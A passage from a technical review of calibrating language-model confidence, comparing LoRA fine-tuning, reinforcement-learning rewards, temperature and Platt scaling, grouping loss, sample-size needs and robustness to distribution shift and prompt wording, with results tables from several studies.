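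LoRA also needed a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Adding the penalty lowered average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but hardly changed AUROC (70.2% without it, 71.6% with it).

The estimates transferred fairly well across subjects and question formats. The training data contained almost no social science, yet the estimates were about as good there as in other subjects. When Kapoor and colleagues trained a model with LoRA on multiple-choice questions and tested it on open-ended ones, it still did better than a probe trained on open-ended questions.

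The models learned, in part, which questions tend to be hard. To test this, the team replaced the answers in the training data with other, wrong answers but kept the original labels, so only the question could help predict the label. An estimator trained on this data did about as well as the probe but much worse than one trained on the real answers.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Li and colleagues used their tokenised Brier score to train models to state a percentage. The training needed only 2,000 answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and about four minutes on four graphics cards. For Llama 3.1 8B, their LoRA updates contain about 3.4 million numbers, roughly three times as many as a 256-token soft prompt.

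Each cell gives the figure before training, then after. "Elsewhere" is the average over four datasets of mathematics, trivia, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, elsewhere | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, elsewhere | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480, 0.041 | 0.226, 0.125 | 0.688, 0.738 | 0.568, 0.658 | 36.2%, 33.2% | 65.6%, 63.6% |
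| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631, 0.421 | 0.315, 0.254 | 0.686, 0.718 | 0.598, 0.678 | 29.0%, 28.6% | 63.7%, 63.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677, 0.103 | 0.380, 0.210 | 0.520, 0.791 | 0.522, 0.654 | 31.6%, 30.4% | 59.5%, 59.1% |

Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on, so a proper loss and trainable weights are not always enough. The choice of training questions also matters. When the team trained Llama on school mathematics problems instead, its ECE was lower on mathematics (0.075 rather than 0.128) but higher on HotpotQA (0.231 rather than 0.041).

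Much of the improvement was possible without changing the model. Li and colleagues also trained a single linear layer on the frozen Llama's final internal vector, starting from the model's own output weights. Averaged over all five datasets, ECE was 0.277 for the untrained model, 0.131 for the linear layer and 0.108 for LoRA. AUROC was 0.592, 0.656 and 0.674, respectively. The linear layer therefore achieved 86% of LoRA's improvement in ECE and 78% of its improvement in AUROC.

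An even simpler method, using the probability that the untrained Llama assigned to its own answer being true, matched LoRA on ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.669. Its ECE was poor, at 0.343. Platt scaling might have corrected much of that, but the team did not include a fitted map in the comparison.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a team at MIT had Qwen2.5 7B write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the confidence score.

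The team trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant paragraphs removed. Each cell in the table gives the HotpotQA result, then the average over six other datasets. The classifier is a second 7B model, trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.54 | 39.7%, 53.3% |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.50 | 63.0%, 53.9% |
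| The same, with a linear probe | 0.10, 0.38 | 0.55, 0.53 | 63.0%, 53.9% |
| The same, with a classifier | 0.07, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.58 | 63.0%, 53.9% |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 0.03, 0.21 | 0.69, 0.68 | 62.1%, 56.2% |

Adding confidence to the reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. The AUROC of 0.68 on the other datasets is the strongest result, because both the probe and the classifier did much worse there.

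The HotpotQA result is less impressive than the ECE suggests. The Brier score fell from 0.37 with the ordinary reward to 0.21 with the new one, but a model that is right 62.1% of the time would score 0.235 by reporting 0.621 for every answer. The average probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers better than the trained confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. Its ECE was 0.36, but again nobody fitted a recalibration map to these probabilities.

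The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When the team asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis, and skipping it shortened responses from 249 tokens to 113.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave weaker transfer. ECE on mathematics was 0.10, compared with 0.26 under the ordinary reward. On five other datasets, ECE was 0.25 compared with 0.49, but accuracy was also lower, at 50.9% compared with 52.5%. A warm-up on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by the model DeepSeek-R1 improved ECE on the other datasets to 0.18 but lowered accuracy to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

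### Can an accurate model always be calibrated?

On multiple-choice questions, a developer can calibrate the probabilities the model assigns to the answers themselves. Xiao, Hou and colleagues did this in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) for four models that post-training on human preferences had made overconfident. They trained LoRA updates on 3,000 questions from three exam-style datasets to minimize the log loss on the letter of the correct option. They then tested the models on 2,000 more questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge.

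Each ECE cell gives the original model, temperature scaling and fine-tuning, in that order. Each accuracy cell gives the original and the fine-tuned model.

| Model | ECE, same datasets | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, same datasets | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195, 0.113, 0.024 | 0.121, 0.068, 0.069 | 62.3%, 64.1% | 78.1%, 80.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 0.060, 0.038 | 0.085, 0.022, 0.033 | 43.4%, 44.8% | 52.3%, 61.7% |
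| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.067, 0.054 | 0.133, 0.116, 0.023 | 62.1%, 66.1% | 66.4%, 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.080, 0.065 | 0.132, 0.099, 0.042 | 63.3%, 65.1% | 75.7%, 78.6% |

Fine-tuning had the lowest ECE on the training datasets for every model, and accuracy also rose. On ARC-Challenge, it clearly beat temperature scaling for two models and did slightly worse for the other two. Temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning for all four models on the training datasets when the team measured calibration separately for each option letter. The team did not report AUROC, so the study does not show whether fine-tuning improved ranking.

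To explain why accuracy did not suffer, Xiao and colleagues define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. They call a model below the threshold "calibratable", meaning that training can in principle calibrate it without lowering its accuracy, and a model above it "non-calibratable", because no model that accurate has an ECE of zero.

They moved their models into the second group by also training on the text of the questions. To limit the damage to calibration, they added a term that sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the confidence toward it. For Llama, accuracy on the training datasets rose to 83.4%, but ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Training with the new loss but without the extra term gave about 90% accuracy and poor calibration. Training with the extra term alone pushed the model toward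 random guessing, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

This shows a trade-off between two training losses, but it doesn't prove that accurate models must be miscalibrated. If the model that is right 83.4% of the time gave every option it chose a probability of 0.834, its answers would stay the same and its ECE on those questions would be zero. The threshold therefore describes what a particular architecture and training method can produce. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to calculate it.

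The extra accuracy was also mostly limited to the training datasets, where the more accurate versions beat the simply fine-tuned ones by 15 to 19 points. On ARC-Challenge, the two were within 1.4 points of each other for every model.

### Building temperature scaling into training

A single temperature can't correct two subjects that need different corrections. This happens, for example, if a model has 90% confidence in all its history and mathematics answers but is right 70% of the time in history and 90% in mathematics. Jin, Wang and colleagues address this by training the weights and the temperature together in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026). Their team shares members with Xiao's.

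Their method nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one trains the weights with log loss, after scaling and shifting each token's logit by adjustable amounts. The outer one chooses those amounts to make the model's probabilities on held-out questions as spread out as possible, which requires no labels. Solving both exactly would require second derivatives across billions of weights, so the method approximates the inner solution with a few ordinary gradient steps.

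The outer objective spreads the probabilities out, which is the reverse of what test-time prompt tuning does, and both methods' objectives ignore whether the answers are right. Spreading helps an overconfident model, but too much makes the model underconfident, and only the inner log loss limits it. Jin and colleagues report the clearest advantages on datasets outside the training domain.

But the case against a single temperature is weaker than they suggest. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.118 to 0.076, about halfway to the 0.042 that fine-tuning achieved.

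### Teaching a model to follow a distribution

Models can also learn to produce outputs with requested probabilities. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for a single random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with mean 4. A well-calibrated model gives each number as often as the distribution specifies. This differs from calibrated confidence in an answer, since a random number is neither right nor wrong.

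LoRA updates trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others reduced the models' error by a median factor of two to four. The reduction was in this range both when the training supplied the correct probability of every possible next token and when it supplied only numbers drawn at random from the distribution.

The success of random draws is relevant to confidence because training on "yes" and "no" labels also relies on next-token training to recover a probability that can't be learned from any single example.

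Retraining for calibration substantially lowered the models' scores on school mathematics. On a combined test of general ability, eight of the 12 models scored highest before retraining. GPT-OSS 20B dropped from 0.463 to 0.332 with one kind of training and to 0.389 with the other, although Qwen3 14B improved slightly with both. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short replies without reasoning may make the models less likely to reason at length.

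### Steering, LoRA and DART

Steering is an alternative to retraining that leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) compared steering with LoRA on seven models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They reasoned that a model should be less confident when a question has several possible meanings. For each of four kinds of ambiguity, they found a direction by taking the average difference between a model's activations for ambiguous sentences and for clearer rewrites.

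Their own method, DART, trains LoRA updates with a penalty for changing the internal vectors in any other direction. For each training question,

loss = (1 − λ) · log loss + λ · ‖change outside the ambiguity directions‖²,

where λ is the model's current probability for the correct answer. A question that the model gets badly wrong mainly trains it to answer correctly. Once the model is confident in the correct answer, the penalty dominates.

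The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, many of them ambiguous. The team trained on 5,000 questions and tested on 5,036 others. Calibration error is a smooth version of ECE that doesn't use bins. Utility measures how well the confidences support decisions about when to rely on an answer, and F1 measures word overlap with the reference answers. Higher is better for both.

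| Method | Calibration error | Utility | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

LoRA produced most of the improvement. DART lowered the calibration error further, but it barely changed utility and lost some of LoRA's gain in F1. Steering helped only a little and made the answers worse. It also didn't consistently beat steering in random directions, so its small effect may have little to do with ambiguity.

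For multiple choice, the team trained the models on 5,000 questions in the style of MMLU, then applied the same LoRA updates to TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Calibration improved on both. When the models stated their confidence as a number instead, the gains were generally smaller.

Nikas and colleagues then fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a related map to every version of each model. The maps greatly reduced calibration error in every version, including the original. Models retrained with LoRA or DART and then given a map often had higher utility than the original model with a map, so retraining had improved something that a map couldn't. For six of the seven models, steering's gain in utility disappeared once the original model also had a map. Soft prompts should be tested the same way, against the original model with a map.

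### Soft prompts against LoRA

None of these studies trained a soft prompt, so none compares soft prompts with LoRA on the same calibration loss. Zhong and colleagues used different answers and reported UBCE and Brier scores rather than ECE and AUROC, so their results can't provide that comparison either.

The indirect evidence favours LoRA, but perhaps not by much. LoRA beat Kapoor and colleagues' probe, Li and colleagues' linear layer and Nikas and colleagues' steering, all of which left the model frozen. But the probe and the linear layer could only read vectors the model computed from ordinary input, and steering added the same vector for every question. A soft prompt can change the model's vectors differently for each question. In Mrykhin and Malykh's experiments, soft tokens raised a probe's AUROC by up to 0.11, while Li and colleagues' linear layer trailed LoRA by only 0.02. The models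 and questions differ, so this shows only that soft tokens could plausibly close the gap with LoRA.

He et al. also found that models trained with prefix tuning and LoRA had similar calibration on unfamiliar datasets, but they trained RoBERTa on the tasks themselves rather than on confidence.

### The price of a changed model

Retraining usually reduces accuracy only slightly on average, but the loss can be larger on particular tasks. Li and colleagues' three models lost between 0.4 and 2.1 points on average outside HotpotQA, but each lost between 3 and 6 points on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. The average losses are similar to the 1.9 points that Llama lost on MMLU with Zhong and colleagues' soft prompt.

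A developer therefore has to retest a retrained model on everything it is used for. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare replies from the original and fine-tuned models to check general quality. GPT-4 chose the fine-tuned version between 46% and 62% of the time, so little quality seems to have been lost. But Nikas and colleagues found that after LoRA or DART training, Llama 3.1 8B often failed to give both a valid answer and a valid confidence on AmbigQA.

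Using the retrained model only to judge answers, while the original model writes them, avoids most of these problems. Kapoor and colleagues did this. The judge can also be a different model from the one that writes the answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to rate answers from GPT-4o, whose weights they could not access. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

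Soft prompts are therefore not the only method that can leave the answers untouched. Their remaining advantages over LoRA are smaller files and, if the soft tokens come after the answer, less computation. LoRA updates change the model's keys and values, so the model has to process the question and answer again.

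## What can no post-hoc correction recover?

A correction that uses only the confidence score can't recover differences between answers that received the same score, however much data the developer has. Soft tokens can sometimes recover them because they act before the model computes the score, but only if the frozen weights can compute something that separates those answers. Neither kind of correction is guaranteed to work on new kinds of question or with a differently worded prompt.

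### Three parts of the Brier score

Suppose a model is asked equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Since 70% of all the answers are right, ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the model reported 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones, its score would be the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. The difference of 0.04 comes from giving easy and hard questions the same confidence.

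Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give the general formula. Let S be the confidence in an answer, C the share of right answers among all those with that confidence, and Q the chance that this particular answer is right, given everything available about the question and the answer. Then

Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The term with S and C is the squared calibration error. The term with C and Q is the grouping loss, which measures how much the true chances vary among answers with the same confidence. The rest is irreducible uncertainty. Every proper scoring rule splits in a similar way. The log loss in the example is 0.61, of which 0.10 is grouping loss and 0.51 is irreducible.

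The table applies the formula to four ways of reporting confidence on these questions.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Calibration term | Grouping loss | Irreducible | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 if easy, 0.7 if hard | 0.145 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.194 |
| 0.9 if easy, 0.5 if hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

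A map on the confidence score changes only S, so it can remove only the calibration term. The best possible map replaces each S with its C. It can turn the first row into the second, or the third into the fourth, but not the second into the fourth. The overconfident model in the third row is therefore a better starting point than the perfectly calibrated one in the second.

Maps that must preserve the order of confidences can lose a little more. Suppose answers at confidence 0.6 are right 80% of the time, answers at 0.9 are right 60% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. The ideal map would swap their order. The best order-preserving map assigns 0.7 to both, which adds 0.01 to the Brier score. Dey, Kumar and colleagues call this the pooling gap in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026).

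How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on what information counts as available. Dey and colleagues imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is wrong exactly when it confuses minutes with hours. Anyone who checked the units could predict every mistake, so the model's entire Brier score of 0.16 is grouping loss. For a soft prompt, the available information is whatever the frozen model can compute from the text, which may be much less than a careful human grader would notice.

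### Grouping loss in real models

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe Q for a single answer. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a way to estimate a lower bound. The method takes answers with similar confidence, divides them into regions using a decision tree on the network's internal vectors, and compares the regions' accuracies on held-out data. In the example above, a perfect division would give accuracies of 90% and 50%, and the estimate would be the full 0.04. If the division put a quarter of each half on the wrong side, the accuracies would be 80% and 60%, and the estimate would be only 0.01. The method also corrects for overestimation that arises because small regions' accuracies differ by chance and because wide confidence bins mix answers with different confidences.

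Most of the 15 image classifiers tested had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Isotonic regression fixed the calibration error but left the grouping loss as it was. The classifiers had little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. The text model BART showed the same pattern when judging whether a question belonged to a given topic, with no evidence of grouping loss on the five topics used in training but clear signs of it on five new ones.

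*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel et al., 2024) found the problem in generative models too. The researchers asked Mistral 7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Confidence matched accuracy closely overall, and reasonably well for Americans and French people, but very badly for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Their remedy fits a separate map for each group of questions. This is still a post-hoc correction, but it can reduce grouping loss because it uses information about the question as well as the score.

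Dey and colleagues measured how much such extra information helps for four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They trained predictors of correctness on the models' internal vectors and answer probabilities, then replaced each predictor with the closest order-preserving map of the confidence score. On BoolQ, the replacement raised the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, it clearly raised the score for only one model, by 0.010. Adding the internal vectors to a predictor that already used the probabilities of all the answer options gave a clear improvement in only two of eight cases, by 0.008 and 0.011.

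These figures are for ordinary input, and soft tokens can make the internal vectors more informative, as they did in Mrykhin and Malykh's experiments. But if no choice of soft tokens makes the frozen weights treat the easy and hard halves differently, training with a proper loss can do no better than give every answer a confidence of 0.7, which doesn't recover the 0.04.

### A temperature of 47.9

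If a map g is strictly increasing, then p > p′ implies g(p) > g(p′), so g never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence. AUROC depends only on such comparisons, so it stays the same, as does accuracy at each level of coverage. A developer who used to accept answers above 0.8 can select the same answers by moving the threshold to g(0.8). Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when the slope a is positive. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring confidences into ties, which may change AUROC slightly, but it can't reverse the order of two answers.

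Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA with a reward for correct answers only, then tested it on MedQA medical exam questions. The model answered fewer than 60% of them correctly but stated confidences between 0.5 and 1. The best temperature was about 47.9, which lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.51 and one of 0.99 to 0.52. After this correction, all the model's confidences fell between roughly 0.50 and 0.62.

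The value 0.62 is the confidence that temperature scaling gave to answers with a stated confidence of 1. The logit of 1 is infinite, so the fit must have replaced the 1 with a number just below it, and the best temperature partly depends on that number. The effect on selection doesn't depend on it. The team wanted 75% accuracy on the questions the model answered, but only 66.6% of the validation answers with a stated confidence of 1 were right. Temperature scaling lowered the confidence of these answers to 0.62, but 66.6% of them were still right, and no threshold reached the target before or after scaling.

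To change the ranking, the team had to train the model differently. Their reward depends on where an answer's confidence ranks in a large batch, and it rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones more heavily near the top. On MedQA, the model reached 78.9% accuracy, but only by withholding 97% of its answers. On two versions of HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for a model trained with the reward for correctness and confidence from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. However, 66.0% of its most confident tenth of answers were right, compared with 53.5% for the better-calibrated model.

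A map can still change decisions if the threshold is fixed. In one of Dey and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, a system accepted answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more and sent the rest for review. Refitting the map lowered a Qwen model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

### How many labelled answers?

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive measured ECE, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. With N answers spread evenly over M bins, its average is roughly

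measured ECE ≈ 0.8 · √(M · p(1 − p) / N).

With 15 bins and p(1 − p) around 0.2, this gives 0.14 for 100 labelled answers, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.014 for 10,000. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 19,000 labelled answers. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE on a test set of 1,000 questions is therefore hard to interpret.

Improvements in the Brier score are easier to detect. In the opening example, lowering every confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 improves the score by 0.04. About 80 labelled answers are enough to make that gain twice its standard error. The number needed is inversely proportional to the gain, so an improvement of 0.004 requires about 800.

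Formally guaranteeing that a correction helps can require many labelled prompts. In simulations where the possible gains were small, Dey and colleagues used confidence intervals that hold for several corrections at once and make few assumptions. These intervals never confirmed an improvement, even with 2,000 labelled prompts. A betting test was more sensitive. Its stake starts at 1. For each labelled prompt, the stake is multiplied by more than 1 if the correction reduced the squared error and by less than 1 if the correction increased the error. If the correction doesn't help on average, the expected stake never exceeds 1, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of finishing at 20 or more. When the team replayed real answers in 47,400 different allocations, a helpful correction passed the betting test 43% of the time and a more conventional test 15% of the time. Corrections that didn't pass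 could still be useful, but the labels didn't prove it.

Fitting a simple correction can take very few labels. Suppose a model always states the same confidence, and a developer replaces it with the accuracy observed on n labelled answers. If the true accuracy is p, sampling error adds p(1 − p)/n to the Brier score on average. With 70% accuracy and 16 labels, that is 0.013, well below the 0.04 reduction from lowering the stated confidence from 0.9 to about 0.7.

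Soft-prompt tuning fits far more parameters than temperature scaling, which fits only one number to all the examples. Zhong and colleagues trained at least 131 parameters per training example. That many parameters could fit accidents of the training set, though the risk is smaller than the count suggests because the frozen weights restrict what the soft prompt can do. Li and colleagues trained 3.4 million LoRA parameters on only 2,000 answers, and calibration improved on other datasets as well. But ASPIRE's soft prompts ranked answers much better with 50,000 examples than with 1,000. There seems to be no experiment that compares soft prompts with temperature scaling on the same labels while varying the number of labels.

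### When the questions change

Grouping loss on one set of questions can become calibration error on another. In the opening example, a confidence of 0.7 is calibrated only when easy and hard questions are equally common. If 80% of new questions are hard, accuracy falls to 58%, and a model that still outputs 0.7 has an ECE of 0.12. A model that outputs 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones stays calibrated for any mix of the two.

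In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran a large benchmark of uncertainty methods on classification problems whose test data differed from the training data. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), they showed that calibration gets worse under such shifts even where accuracy partly holds up.

Without labels for the new questions, no method can rule out miscalibration on them. Two new subjects could have questions and confidence scores that look the same, even though the model is right 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. Any correction must report the same confidence in both, so it will be off by at least 0.2 in one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that every method has a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of two indistinguishable subjects.

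They also tested how often corrections fail in practice. Thirteen language models judged whether answers were right in eight areas, ranging from mathematics to summarisation, and stated their confidence. Platt scaling fitted in one area did harm in 34% of transfers to another. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new area did harm in 9%. The comparison slightly favours temperature scaling, which fits one parameter instead of two, and each transfer had only 24 test questions. Even so, fitting a correction on a few labelled answers from the new area seems to work better than reusing one fitted elsewhere.

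A drop in accuracy is, by itself, a poor sign that a correction has failed. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while the average corrected confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the calibration error must be at least 0.15. But if confidence also falls to 0.60, there may be no calibration error. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, the correlation between the change in accuracy and how badly the corrected confidences did was only 0.25, and 0.09 when a second model had written the answers. A formal test based on the same idea detected only 13% of failures, even with 1,024 labels.

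Other recent work on language models also finds corrections that transfer badly. Jin and colleagues report that temperature scaling only partly reduced Mistral 7B's overconfidence outside the training domain; its most confident answers were still right less often than their confidence implied. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a correction based on token probabilities had a low ECE on familiar data, but did worse than the raw probabilities when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another. A version that learned its first stage from data transferred better.

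Unlabelled questions can help if a developer is willing to assume that a probe's errors average out among answers with the same confidence. Dey and colleagues trained a probe on labelled questions from one source, ran it on 500 unlabelled questions from another, and fitted an order-preserving map to its predictions. Across six shifts in difficulty, task or subject, this lowered the Brier score by 5% to 16% compared with isotonic regression fitted on the original source. If the probe's predictions are always 0.08 too high, the map's are too, and more unlabelled data can't remove the resulting loss of 0.08² = 0.0064. On harder mathematics problems, the method helped Llama 3.2 3B overall but made its confidence worse on prealgebra.

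A soft prompt is exposed to the same distribution shifts and has more ways to fail. Temperature scaling preserves the ranking even when the temperature is wrong, but soft tokens can make the ranking worse and, if they come before the answer, the answer too. CLIP's overconfidence on new classes after tuning is an example of failure under shift.

### When the wording changes

A model's measured calibration also depends on the text before its answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the context in which they measured the probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives averages over five models and four datasets.

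| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| A request for a guess and its probability | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE is almost the same with both prompts, but the errors run in opposite directions. The models were underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset when given the question alone, and overconfident in all 20 when given the longer request. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which falls between those of the two token readings, so the context also affects whether stated or token-based confidence looks better. Kim and Kang found that this ranking clearly reversed in eight combinations by ECE and in eight by AUROC.

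Part of the effect arises because the models had written their answers under the longer request, so when Kim and Kang used the question alone, they measured the probability of an answer given in another context. But a plain instruction to give a short guess, with no mention of confidence, produced most of the change in ranking.

No increasing map could have produced that rise in AUROC. With the same weights and the same answers, a different prompt separated right answers from wrong ones much better. This makes it more plausible that trained soft tokens can reduce grouping loss. It also means that better wording might provide part of a soft prompt's apparent benefit.

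The phrasing of the question matters too. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected one answer to each of six paraphrases of a question instead of six answers to a single wording. The spread of the answers better indicated which were wrong, and accuracy did not fall. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence methods across 12 models and four prompt styles and found that none was best throughout.

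Good scores under one prompt don't ensure that confidence depends on what the answer means rather than how the prompt is worded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods, including Platt scaling, on nine models. Some methods with good calibration or ranking gave different confidences when the prompt was reworded, or barely changed their confidence when the answer's meaning changed. A simulation shows how the second problem can go unnoticed. Each question has its own chance of a right answer, and the confidence always equals that chance, whatever the answer is. ECE is 0.01 and AUROC is 0.83, although right and wrong answers to the same question get the same confidence. A soft prompt trained on one answer per question could learn to base confidence on the question alone and still do well on the usual tests.

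Soft tokens are part of the context, so adding them changes the conditions under which a developer measures confidence. Improving one confidence reading may not improve another. For example, Zhong and colleagues' soft prompt greatly improved the stated confidence of one Qwen model but slightly worsened its "yes" reading. The soft tokens also share attention with the surrounding text, so a new system prompt or question format could alter their effect. A temperature fitted before the soft tokens were added may be wrong afterwards, so the developer has to refit it with them in place.
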